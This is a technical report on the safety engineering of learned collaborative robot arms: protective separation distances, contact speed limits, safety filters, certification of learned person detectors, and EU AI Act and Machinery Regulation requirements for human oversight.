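*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates S_h as v_h(T_r + T_s) and S_r as v_r·T_r, where v_h and v_r are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other, T_r is the reaction time and T_s is the stopping time. If the arm slows at a constant rate, S_s is v_r·T_s/2.

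Suppose somebody walks towards the handover arm at 1.6 metres per second. The arm moves at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. The three allowances add up to 0.2 metres. Then the arm learns from a few quick workers to move at 1.5 metres per second. With the same braking force, its stopping time rises from 0.3 to 0.45 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 1.5 m/s |
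|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, S_h | 1.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.55 = 0.88 m |
| Arm's movement while reacting, S_r | 0.10 m | 0.15 m |
| Arm's movement while braking, S_s | 0.15 m | 0.34 m |
| Allowances, C + Z_d + Z_r | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance, S_p | 1.09 m | about 1.57 m |

The arm is 50% faster and needs 44% more distance from the person. Half of the increase is the extra distance the person walks because the arm takes longer to stop.

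If the protective distance stayed at 1.09 metres, the faster arm would not stop in time. Even with perfect sensors, it would reach the person 0.4 seconds after detection, still moving at 0.5 metres per second. The integrator can prevent this with a fixed speed cap, or the safety controller can use the arm's actual speed to calculate the protective distance, so that a faster arm has to slow down earlier.

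Many cells have two fields around the robot. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the arm stops when somebody enters the inner field and runs at its normal speed when the outer field is clear. When somebody is only in the outer field, the arm's speed increases linearly with their distance. This works only if the normal speed stays at the value the integrator used to size the fields, so the learning software must not be able to raise it above that value.

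The inputs also need checking, such as how fast a person is assumed to move. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.6 metres per second for a person approaching the robot. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses 2.0 metres per second in any direction and cites ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective devices. Engineers generally use the lower value for walking and the higher one for a fast reach. Workers at the handover bench are already close to the arm, so 2.0 is the safer choice, and it raises the two distances to 1.25 and 1.79 metres. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes only 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small. In the handover cell, that assumption would reduce the 1.09-metre distance to 0.77 metres.

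According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, reaction time has to include the slowest case, not just typical computing times. With the arm moving at 1.0 metre per second, every additional 0.1 seconds adds 26 centimetres to the required separation distance. The paper's framework leaves the robot's stopping distance, S_s, out of that calculation because it aims to slow the robot early enough to avoid stops. This looks risky, because a person can still stumble towards the arm, and S_s is 34 centimetres when the arm is moving at 1.5 metres per second.

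A conservative calculation allows little collaboration. Parma and colleagues set the reaction time at 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and the allowance at 0.25 metres. With these values, the classical rule lets the arm approach at about 0.57 metres per second from a metre away and forbids any approach within about half a metre. Most workers waiting at a bench for a part are within that distance for much of the shift.

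### How fast the arm may touch somebody

Closer in, the integrator has to limit the contact itself. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the method, which treats the affected part of the body as a spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F has stored an energy of F²/2k. The energy available in the collision is ½μv², where v is the speed of approach and μ combines the effective masses of the robot, m_r, and of the body part, m_h:

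1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

If F is the highest permitted force, setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F/√(μk)

The following figures are illustrative; a real design would take its force limits from the annex to ISO 10218. If the permitted force is 150 newtons and a person's torso has an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, a robot arm with an effective mass of 7 kilograms may move at up to 0.39 metres per second. If the arm's load increases by 4 kilograms, the limit drops to 0.32 metres per second.

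For a free hand, with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the speed limit is 0.74 metres per second with the light part and 0.73 with the heavy one. The hand is so light that it moves out of the way. If the hand is against the bench, it cannot move away, and μ becomes the full effective mass of the arm. Even at the same permitted force, the limits fall to 0.21 and 0.17 metres per second. A learned handover point that drifts towards the bench top can therefore be more dangerous than a somewhat faster movement in open space.

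The energy limits in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) show the same gap. In the paper's handover test, the arm could carry up to 0.265 joules into contact with a free hand but only 0.014 joules into contact with a trapped one. With an effective mass of 7 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of 28 and 6 centimetres per second.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) tested such limits with a pendulum in place of a person. The measured energy stayed below the permitted value for every mass. It was far below at higher speeds, which might mean that the elastic model used in the calculation is wrong, although in this test the error was on the safe side.

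The formula does not account for the shape of the part. A bracket's edge concentrates the same force on a small area, so the standard also limits pressure. The force limit and stiffness apply only to the part of the body that the integrator assessed, so the region where the arm may learn should end well below the face of any worker, including the shortest and anyone seated.

### A fixed layer around the learned controller

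An integrator can rarely show that a learned controller will never command a dangerous movement if the controller is a neural network with millions of parameters. The usual alternative is a safety filter, which is separate software that does not learn and that checks every command before it reaches the motors. If the filter works correctly, the learned controller's errors will not hurt anyone.

One design, the SARA shield system in *A General Safety Framework*, switches to a backup controller. As Thumm and colleagues describe it, the software first adds a complete stop to the end of the next short piece of the intended movement. It then calculates the space the arm could occupy until it stands still and the space the person could reach in the same time. The arm carries out the piece only if the two spaces do not overlap. Otherwise, it follows the stop that the software approved one step earlier.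 Such a stop is always available because the arm starts at rest and moves on only when it has an approved stop.

Stopping a robot arm is not always safe, because an arm that stops while pinning somebody's hand against the bench keeps it pinned. The version of SARA shield in *A General Safety Framework* therefore allows the arm much less energy where it could trap a body part.

Predictive safety filters are more flexible than switching designs, which either run the learned command or stop the robot. A predictive filter searches for the command closest to the learned one from which the robot can still reach a safe state. It might slow the arm to 0.6 metres per second where a switching design would halt it. This takes more computing time, because the software must repeatedly solve an optimisation problem over a stretch of future movement.

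Control barrier functions need less foresight. The engineer chooses a function h of the system's state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe:

h(x) ≥ 0

The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. While h is large, it may fall quickly. Near zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the system starts in a safe state and the filter can always find a permitted command, the system stays safe.

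Suppose the arm moves in a straight line towards a worker who stands still, and the integrator wants to keep at least 0.3 metres between them. If d is the distance, then h = d − 0.3. An arm that approaches at speed u reduces h at the same rate, so the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α at 2 per second, the arm may approach at 1.0 metre per second from 0.8 metres away, but only at 0.4 from half a metre away. If the learned controller outputs 0.7 metres per second at half a metre, the filter sends 0.4 to the motors, but it would pass on an output of 0.3 unchanged.

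If the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the condition becomes u ≤ αh − 1.6. At 0.8 metres, this gives −0.6, so the arm has to back away at 0.6 metres per second. A real arm cannot reverse instantly, and this simple version does not account for the time it needs to brake. Parma and colleagues therefore base h on the smallest distance that would occur during a worst-case stop, minus a fixed margin of 0.25 metres.

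*CBF-RL* (2025) instead uses such a filter while training a humanoid to climb stairs, so that the robot can later operate without it. This saves computing time, but near people it would mean relying on learned behaviour again. It makes more sense there to train with the filter and also keep one in place afterwards. In a simulation in *SAGE* (2026), a barrier-function filter reduced collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand time steps but also cut task success from 67.3% to 59.3%. Training the learned controllers to account for the filter raised success to 71.0% and reduced collisions to 0.5 per thousand. Some collisions remained because the filter relied on a predictive model that was sometimes wrong.

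### Tests on real arms

Römer and colleagues tested learned controllers on a Franka robot arm working beside people. The arm took blocks from a person's moving hand, put a forkful of food into a mouth, and sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table. The measured feeding trials used a printed face instead of a person. The team trained the controllers on 50 demonstrations per task and ran 30 trials of each controller on each task.

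Without a filter, the arm broke the safety limits 56% of the time on average, and at least once in every trial. A violation meant that the arm was moving too fast when contact was possible, not that it hit someone. With the filter, the researchers recorded no violations, and average task success was 80%, compared with 79% without it. In the block handover, which is similar to this report's example except that the robot takes the part, success fell from 100% to 97% with one controller and rose from 77% to 80% with the other.

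The filter slows or stops the arm but keeps it on its planned path. In the sorting task, Römer and colleagues compared it with a barrier-function filter that could push the arm away from the person. The braking filter succeeded in 80% of trials and took 32.6 seconds on average, while the barrier-function filter succeeded in 43% and took 35.8 seconds. When the barrier-function filter pushed the arm aside, the arm often ended up in positions that the demonstrations had not covered, and the learned controller could not recover.

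This is the best evidence so far that a filter can make a learned handover safe without ruining it, but the sample is small. Even with no violations in 30 trials, the true violation rate could be nearly 10% at the 95% confidence level. The case for safety therefore depends mainly on the filter's mathematical proof, which assumes that the sensors locate people within a known error and that nobody moves faster than set limits.

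Parma and colleagues measured how much safety limits slow a robot down. They used a Universal Robots UR10e arm that repeated a pick-and-place task, first in a simulation with recorded human movements and then with a live person. In just over four simulated hours, the arm completed 41 laps with the baseline, a classical separation monitor that assumes the person is walking straight at the robot. With a barrier function based on the person's measured acceleration, it completed 789 laps and reached 93% of its target points. A version that was free to swerve completed 994 laps, but it reached only 63% of its points and its detours took it into the worker's space.

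In the live test, however, when the person moved quickly towards the robot, the separation sometimes fell below the permitted minimum while the arm was still moving towards them. The arm was braking but could not reverse fast enough. Parma and colleagues conclude that their method "mathematically guarantees safety", but that holds only if people accelerate as the model predicts, and in this test they sometimes did not. A larger margin would help, as Parma and colleagues point out, but it would also reduce the gain in speed. A factory that wants a firm guarantee today may have to accept a speed closer to the slow baseline.

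Based on both experiments, braking on the planned path seems better than dodging for the learned controller and for the worker, who can see where the arm is going. But a stopped arm does not make room for somebody falling towards it.

### What the protection depends on

A safety filter, like the cell's speed control, fails if the detector misses somebody. Its assumptions about how people move are another weak point. If the filter allows for a person moving at top speed in any direction, the arm can do very little near people. If it relies on a prediction of where the person will go, the prediction will occasionally be wrong. Thumm and colleagues propose measuring the prediction error and including it in the limits.

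Their method, conformal prediction, starts with a model that predicts where each of a person's joints will be and how uncertain the prediction is. The researchers run the model on recorded movements not used for training. For each recording, they divide the actual error by the predicted uncertainty, then find the value that covers 99.99% of these scores. In use, the software multiplies each new uncertainty by that value to get the radius of a sphere around the joint's predicted position, and keeps the arm out of that sphere. A target of 99.99% needs at least 9,999 calibration examples, because with fewer, no score is high enough to serve as the limit.

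The median volume that the arm had to avoid was 0.09 cubic metres, compared with 0.69 under the worst-case model. Thumm and colleagues calculate that the rate of dangerous failures is at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 99.999% confidence. This is just under the limit of 10⁻⁶ for performance level d, which collaborative applications commonly target. In a live trial with a Franka arm, the robot stopped every time before the person could reach it.

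The failure rate applies to the simulated test conditions, in which a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. A worker who takes parts from an arm all day might be in its path for 30 minutes per hour. If the risk grows in proportion, the failure rate would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than ten times the limit. The recordings also come from few people. When the researchers calibrated the system on one person's movements and tested it on another's, the predictions missed 1.6 times in 10,000, above the target of once in 10,000.

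Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that certification requires not only a low failure rate but also redundant hardware, which their system lacks. The system also assumes that only one person is present. If the camera image looks unlike the training data, the software can reuse its previous prediction to avoid an interruption, but the calibration does not cover reused predictions. Stopping would be more cautious for a safety function.

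A stricter version of the method, which used a single, larger multiplier for all joints and moments, reduced the calculated failure rate in the same simulation to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That would be low enough to allow a worker to be near the arm for half of every hour. The median volume the arm had to avoid rose to 0.41 cubic metres, still less than with the worst-case model. In the least certain situations, however, the volume was about twice as large as under that model.

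Calibrated bounds hold only while people keep moving as they did in the recordings, and an adaptive robot can change how people move. If the arm learns to deliver parts faster, workers may reach for them earlier and more abruptly. An integrator could collect the calibration data at both ends of the permitted range of speed and position, and collect it again if workers' habits change.

Even with perfect sensing and prediction, a filter enforces only the limits somebody has entered. If the line switches to a heavier bracket and nobody updates the payload, the filter will permit contact speeds that are too high. Changes that don't involve the robot can also make its limits unsafe. In *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021) simulated an arm working with a person at a conveyor belt and searched automatically for conditions that led to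 accidents. Raising the belt speed from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second was enough to violate the safety zone. An integrator can run such searches before deciding how far the arm may adapt.

The Regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for the limits, but in practice the user often decides what the robot does and where. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, argues that this makes the rule on the task and movement space hard to apply, because users' instructions, software updates and new tools keep changing that space. He leaves the solution to future standards.

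Nested limits would solve much of this. The integrator locks the robot's region, top speed and payload. The employer can set tighter limits within these for a particular job, and the learning software works inside the employer's limits. If the employer wants to exceed the integrator's limits, the integrator or another competent person must re-examine the cell, and the change may need a new safety assessment.

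Software can also help choose the limits. The system in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones* tracks where people stand, proposes new safety fields, and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. This is a sensible use of data if an engineer reviews and approves each proposal. If a robot applied one by itself because nobody had stood in a certain corner for a month, it could easily breach the ban on hazardous changes the next time someone stood there.

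## When the safety function itself is learned

The handover cell's speed control and safety filter both rely on the person detector, so the detector's reliability needs separate evidence.

### From the image to the stop

The camera above the bench might take 25 images a second. The network marks places in each image where a person could be and scores them. Software discards the low-scoring places, converts the remaining positions into metres and calculates the distance to the arm. If the distance is too short, the controller slows or stops the arm.

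A detector with a low cut-off score catches more people but also stops the arm for coats on hooks. Summary measures hide this choice. In *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025), a detector scored 100% on mean average precision, which combines results across many cut-offs, but found 87% of the wires in the test images. The paper claims only that it found more than 85% of the objects in every class. One example image shows a human foot, and a detector that finds 85% of feet would miss about one in seven.

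Distance is another source of error, because an ordinary single camera does not measure depth. Software can estimate distance from a person's apparent height. But if it assumes a height of 1.7 metres and the worker is kneeling, with a height of 1.2 metres, it will estimate the worker's distance as 1.4 metres when it is actually 1 metre.

*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) separates distance errors from missed detections. In the team's earlier test, with one participant and a 500-millimetre threshold, a single-camera system missed danger in 0.0% of images and stopped needlessly in 65.0%. The new paper proves that, when positions are accurate, a stopping rule based only on sideways distance never misses a danger that the full distance across the floor would reveal. The rule errs towards stopping because sideways distance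 is never longer than the full distance. A miss rate of zero can therefore result from the rule's geometry and reveal little about how well the camera detects people.

Some systems do not try to distinguish people from other objects. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a neural network uses three-dimensional sensor data to estimate how much of each safety zone is occupied. The robot stops if more than 0.1% of the inner zone is occupied and slows to 70% of its normal speed if only the outer zone exceeds that threshold. If that share is measured by volume, 0.1% of a one-cubic-metre zone is a litre, about twice the volume of a hand. The system intervened repeatedly during a factory deployment as workers came to load and unload material, but the paper describes it as a research prototype and not a certified safety system.

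### What makes a detector miss

A test procedure for construction and farm machines from DGUV Test, the certification arm of Germany's statutory accident insurers, illustrates certifiers' concerns. *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) requires a person to stand or kneel in at least 20 positions, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet. In at least ten more positions, an obstacle hides about a third of the body. The system must detect the person every time.

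The procedure excludes heavy rain, dust, fog and smoke. It also requires a test person between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall, so it does not cover shorter workers or those in wheelchairs. Its permitted detection time of 300 milliseconds may suit a warning in an excavator, but the handover arm's protective distance of 1.09 metres was based on a reaction time of 100 milliseconds. Using 300 milliseconds instead would add 52 centimetres to that distance.

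Adigun and colleagues add the colour of the background and its contrast with the worker. A person in grey overalls is harder to find in front of a grey cabinet, so a change of uniform can suddenly make detection harder. Lenses also get greasy and shelves move. Even if the network stays the same, its images drift away from those it was tested on. This is one reason Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, warn that evidence of robustness can go out of date after deployment.

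Learned safety functions may also be vulnerable to tampering. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the images that learned robot controllers received and caused unsafe movements in at least half of their attempts. That figure does not apply to person detectors, which they did not attack, but both kinds of network depend on images that somebody can manipulate. In a factory, tape over the lens seems more likely than an attack of this kind. If a robot stops needlessly in 65% of images, a worker under pressure to meet a quota has a motive to cover the lens.

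### What a performance level measures

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes how to calculate this rate for a whole function. Engineers start with the architecture, which the standard sorts into categories by how well it withstands faults. They then estimate how long each part lasts before it fails dangerously, what share of those failures the system's self-tests detect, and how well duplicated parts are protected against failing from the same cause, such as overheating.

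The traditional method of assessing safety functions works well for a relay that cuts power to the motors. Manufacturers can measure how fast relays wear out, and a second relay usually still works when the first one sticks. KAN (2021), the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, points out that this method treats only hardware failures as random and attributes every software failure to a systematic fault. It considers this distinction untenable for most machine learning. A person detector can be correct on one image and wrong on a nearly identical one even though no part has failed.

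A camera with excellent electronics can have a very low calculated failure rate and still overlook a kneeling worker. Duplicating the camera in a two-channel design keeps the safety function working if a fault disables one channel, but if both channels run the same network on similar images, both will tend to overlook the same worker. Detection ability needs its own requirements and tests. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft standard for sensors that protect people, covers it alongside functional safety.

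### Three million hours without a failure

Could a manufacturer simply run the detector until the record speaks for itself? If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ requires this probability to be at most 5%, so T must be at least ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show the upper limit |
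|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |

An arm on a single shift runs for about 2,000 hours a year, so the three million hours needed for level d, the usual target, would take 1,500 arms a full year. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The manufacturer also has to notice the failures, and a miss that hurts nobody goes unrecorded unless another sensor detects it.

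Strictly speaking, the count restarts from zero with each new version of the network. A supplier that updates the detector every month would need about 4,100 arms running day and night to finish the count before the next update. Comparing versions on stored images is worthwhile, but retraining the network to detect the kneeling worker may make it worse at detecting someone in a dark jacket.

Counting images instead of hours produces larger numbers, which are easy to misread. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives an aviation example in which a camera system has to recognise an airport sign from a taxiing aircraft. The system must miss fewer than one sign in 5,000 taxi operations, and it confirms a sign once enough images contain it. If the handover detector worked the same way, missing a person in 10% of images and confirming somebody after three hits in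 five images, it would miss 0.9% of people, provided the errors were independent. Errors are rarely independent. For example, a worker behind a stack of trays is behind it in all five images, so the miss rate is closer to 10%.

The target is also much stricter than in the aviation example. If the arm hands over one part a minute and every missed approach is dangerous, level d allows the detector to miss one approach in 60 million. The German procedure requires at least 86 trials with an unobstructed person. Even if these were a random sample of real situations, 86 trials would show only that the miss rate is below 3.4%.

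Thumm and colleagues avoided needing the three million hours for their motion predictor. They first measured how often a joint ended up outside the sphere predicted for it. The upper confidence limit on this rate was 1.3% of predictions. They then replayed the failed predictions 265 billion times in simulation, with the person at random positions around the robot, and counted four undetected contacts. Multiplying the two rates, with their confidence margins, by 900,000 safety checks an hour gave the figure of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. Without the calibration step, the simulation produced 24,722 contacts, equivalent to one dangerous failure every 62 hours.

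The calibrated system's figure includes every contact that the system failed to predict, however light, so it is not an injury rate. The test also assumes that a person is already in view, so the figure excludes any worker whom the system never detected coming in. If the network finds nobody in the image, the software treats the image as unusual and continues with its last prediction.

### Evidence other than test hours

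No single test can show that a learned safety function is safe, so engineers combine several kinds of evidence. The most valuable comes from a second sensor that works on a different principle, such as ultrasound, which is unaffected by dim light or grey overalls. The trade magazine All About Industries reports that Sonair's ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor for robots, has a dangerous failure rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) confirms that ADAR meets performance level d.

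Two different sensors can still fail together, for instance if a trolley blocks both. If each misses one person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, the pair misses one in a million. But if 10% of the misses have a common cause, the pair misses about one in 10,000.

The second layer can also limit the harm. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), a park-cleaning robot's camera detected most test objects, but the evaluators counted only the bumper as a protective device because the camera was not safety-rated. The robot's target speed was 0.3 metres per second when it drove itself. Under remote control it went faster, and the impact exceeded the acceptable force. A fallback of this kind only works up to the speed at which it was tested.

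The integrator can also narrow the conditions in which the detector has to work. It might keep the lighting constant, ban stacks of trays in front of the camera, and stop the arm when a light sensor reads below a set value. A start-up test also helps. Each worker could stand and kneel at marked spots before the shift, and the arm would not start unless the detector found the worker each time.

Runtime monitors check for signs that the detector can't reliably handle its current input. One from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, searches for individual body parts as well as whole people, so a visible forearm can reveal somebody who is mostly hidden. Monitors that flag unfamiliar images seem to help little. In the test by Thumm and colleagues, such a monitor removed only 2 of 436 prediction failures, since most of the failures came from images that looked normal.

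An assurance case organizes this evidence by linking each safety claim to the tests and reasoning that support it. For the handover cell, the top claim might be that the arm never touches a person at more than the permitted contact speed. Claims about detection, braking and payload would support it, each with its own tests. This structure makes gaps easier to find, such as detection tests that include nobody kneeling. But a neat document can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is, and somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

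### What standards and certifiers accept

The international standards bodies do not forbid AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. But it is a technical report, which describes methods and sets no requirements, so a certifier cannot use it to certify a detector. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, Steimers and Bömer praised a draft of the report for its treatment of AI-specific risks but thought other concepts still needed critical discussion.

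Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will cover the same three uses, according to BSI, the British standards body. The record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* calls the series the most promising upcoming standard but notes that nobody can apply it yet. Existing documents hold AI to the same requirements as ordinary software and offer little guidance on which models, error-reduction methods or metrics to use.

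The most instructive decision by a certifier concerns a camera system that recognises hands near a saw blade and lowers the blade beneath the table within a fraction of a second (IFA, 2024). IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, tested the system with varied skin colour, dirt, tattoos, lighting and hand position. The system does not learn in use, and the blade will not start until the camera has recognised both of the operator's hands.

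The hand-detection system passed the type examination, but only as an assistance system. To count it as a protective device, IFA would have needed proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, and IFA considers such proof impossible for machine learning. The ordinary blade guard therefore has to stay. This standard is severe, because conventional devices fail too and performance levels allow them a small failure rate. IFA does not explain why a learned detector with a sufficiently low miss rate should be treated differently. The better argument for its decision is that nobody has yet shown such a rate.

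Newer German rules leave limited room for learned safety functions. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems on machinery* (2026) puts hand detection on saws in class C, which covers systems that intervene but are not part of the machine's risk reduction strategy. If the manufacturer relies on the same function to reduce risk, it moves to class D and must meet all the functional safety requirements, such as those in ISO 13849-1.

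In *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the Czech firm Invanta announced that its camera sensor, which stops machines when it detects a person in a critical zone, had been certified to safety integrity level 1 under EN 61508. The magazine Technický týdeník names TÜV as the certifier. Level 1 corresponds to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which does not meet performance level d, and the announcement does not give the rate at which the sensor misses people. The car industry has its own standard for AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, but the first certificate that TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued under it covers a developer's management processes.

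### What Article 15 asks

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Commission will set a version of these requirements for machinery through delegated acts. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with the system. Cybersecurity means resilience to outsiders who try to alter the system's behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses.

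The article also addresses feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose the person detector retrains on images it labelled itself. Whenever it misses a crouching worker, it stores the image as an empty bench, and the next version becomes more confident that a bench with a crouching worker is empty. Developers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The simplest way is to have people or a different sensor check the labels.

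*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) criticises the Act for never defining "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance and for not explaining accuracy's role in measuring robustness. It also calls the line between robustness and cybersecurity artificial, because the AI Act sorts threats by intent while the EU's Cybersecurity Act covers both intentional and unintentional ones. A jacket that slips over the camera is a robustness problem, but it might become a cybersecurity problem if a worker hangs it there to end the false stops. It is unclear whether an employee counts as an unauthorised third party.

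EU product law normally uses broad wording and leaves the detail to technical standards. Machinery has performance levels, but they were designed for failing parts, so they don't provide the missing measure for a detector that works as built and still misses people. Until a standard provides one, manufacturers can write their own testable claims. As Owotogbe and colleagues explain, a robustness claim has to name the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the pass mark. For the handover cell, the claim could be that a given version of the detector finds a kneeling worker with a third of the body hidden, at 200 to 2,000 lux, in at least 99.99% of approaches. Testing that to 95% confidence takes about 30,000 approaches without a miss, which is tedious but feasible.

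### Keep learning out, or let it in

DGUV Test's *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) argues for keeping learning out of safety functions. It gives preference to conventional technology where that can do the job, but adds that this preference reflects the state of the art and may have to be abandoned as technology advances. It also requires that continuous learning not endanger safety functions, and that neither the AI nor an intruder be able to change them in a way that removes the protection.

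Simple sensors also have blind spots. A laser scanner that scans one plane near the floor can miss an arm reaching across the bench, and a light barrier cannot distinguish a person from a crate. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* presents a prototype camera system that can, so that a robot need not stop for every passing object. According to an interview about the saw in DGUV Forum (2021), the accident insurers' magazine, automatic hand detection will clearly reduce accidents even without complete protection. This is persuasive as long as the blade guard stays on. The interview also includes a warning about overreliance, using the example of a lorry driver who stops looking because the camera usually beeps when somebody is behind the vehicle.

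Much of the disagreement disappears if the learned detector can only add protection. In the handover cell, force limits or a conventional sensor would set the highest speed, and the detector could slow the arm further but never speed it up. If the detector missed a person, the worker would lose the extra margin but keep the basic protection. But factories mostly want the detector to keep the arm moving fast when the camera recognises an approaching shape as a trolley. The detector would then have to be the safety function, and the public evidence does not yet support that at performance level d for somebody who stands beside the arm all day. It is more plausible for light, slow arms, where the risk assessment may call for a lower performance level that can be proven in a feasible number of hours.

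## Human oversight on the shop floor

The speed limits, safety filter and person detector in the handover cell all work without anybody's attention. People still have to deal with whatever these protections miss. Article 14 of the AI Act describes human oversight in this way, as a means of reducing risks, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The provider must deliver a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers to:

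- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. The five abilities have to be "appropriate and proportionate", so not every overseer needs all of them. A worker at the handover bench must be able to stop the arm but doesn't have to interpret the detector's scores.

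These requirements will apply to machinery only through the delegated acts due by August 2028. Until then, the Machinery Regulation has a shorter rule, which applies from January 2027 and requires that it be possible at all times to correct a self-evolving machine to keep it safe. The Regulation doesn't define "correct" or say who must be able to do it. The words "at all times" suggest somebody on site, because an off-duty engineer cannot correct a machine during the night shift.

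Mahler similarly notes that, for autonomous machines, the Regulation provides for human supervision but does not specify when it is necessary or how to staff it. In 2024, he expected other rules, including the AI Act, to settle these details. That looks less likely for machinery since the July 2026 amendment, because the provisions to be carried over do not include the employer's duty to assign competent overseers.

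### Too fast to catch

An arm moving at 1 metre per second closes a gap of 0.3 metres in 0.3 seconds. With the reaction and braking times used earlier for the handover arm, it travels 25 centimetres after the stop command. The worker therefore has the first 5 centimetres of travel, or 0.05 seconds, to notice the problem, decide and press the button.

| Speed of the arm | Distance travelled after the stop command | Time left for the worker to respond |
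|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 25 cm | 0.05 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 9 cm | 0.4 s |
| 0.25 m/s | 3 cm | 1.1 s |

Even somebody who expects a signal and has a finger on the button needs about 0.2 seconds to press it. A worker fitting a bracket with both hands needs far longer. The times in the table are also for a worker who stands still, and leaning towards the arm would leave even less time to react.

An attentive person has a chance to react to a robot arm moving at 0.25 metres per second. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021), a paper on people's involuntary movements near robots, describes this speed as a general safety limit for teaching functions, in which people often have to work close to the arm.

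Experiments can make stopping a robot look easier than it would be in an emergency. In *CALM* (2026), a robot approached seated participants at 0.4 metres per second from 3.5 metres away, and they pressed a mouse button when they wanted it to stop. They had almost nine seconds to respond and no other task. This is a good way to find out how close people will let a robot come, but it provides little evidence of whether they could stop one in an emergency.

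The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Manufacturers must first remove hazards or reduce them through design, then add protective measures, and only then inform users about the remaining risks. An integrator whose robot arm stops too late therefore can't solve the problem with an emergency stop and a sign telling workers to stay alert.

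The backup must be available in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. It must stop the hazard without creating another one. In the handover cell, this means the gripper keeps hold of the bracket when the motors lose power. A stopped arm can keep a hand pinned against the bench, so a worker should also be able to push the arm away or trigger a short retreat.

Each workstation needs an ordinary stop control as well as an emergency stop. The ordinary control may be more useful for oversight, because a worker who merely finds a robot's approach odd may hesitate to hit an emergency button that halts the whole line.

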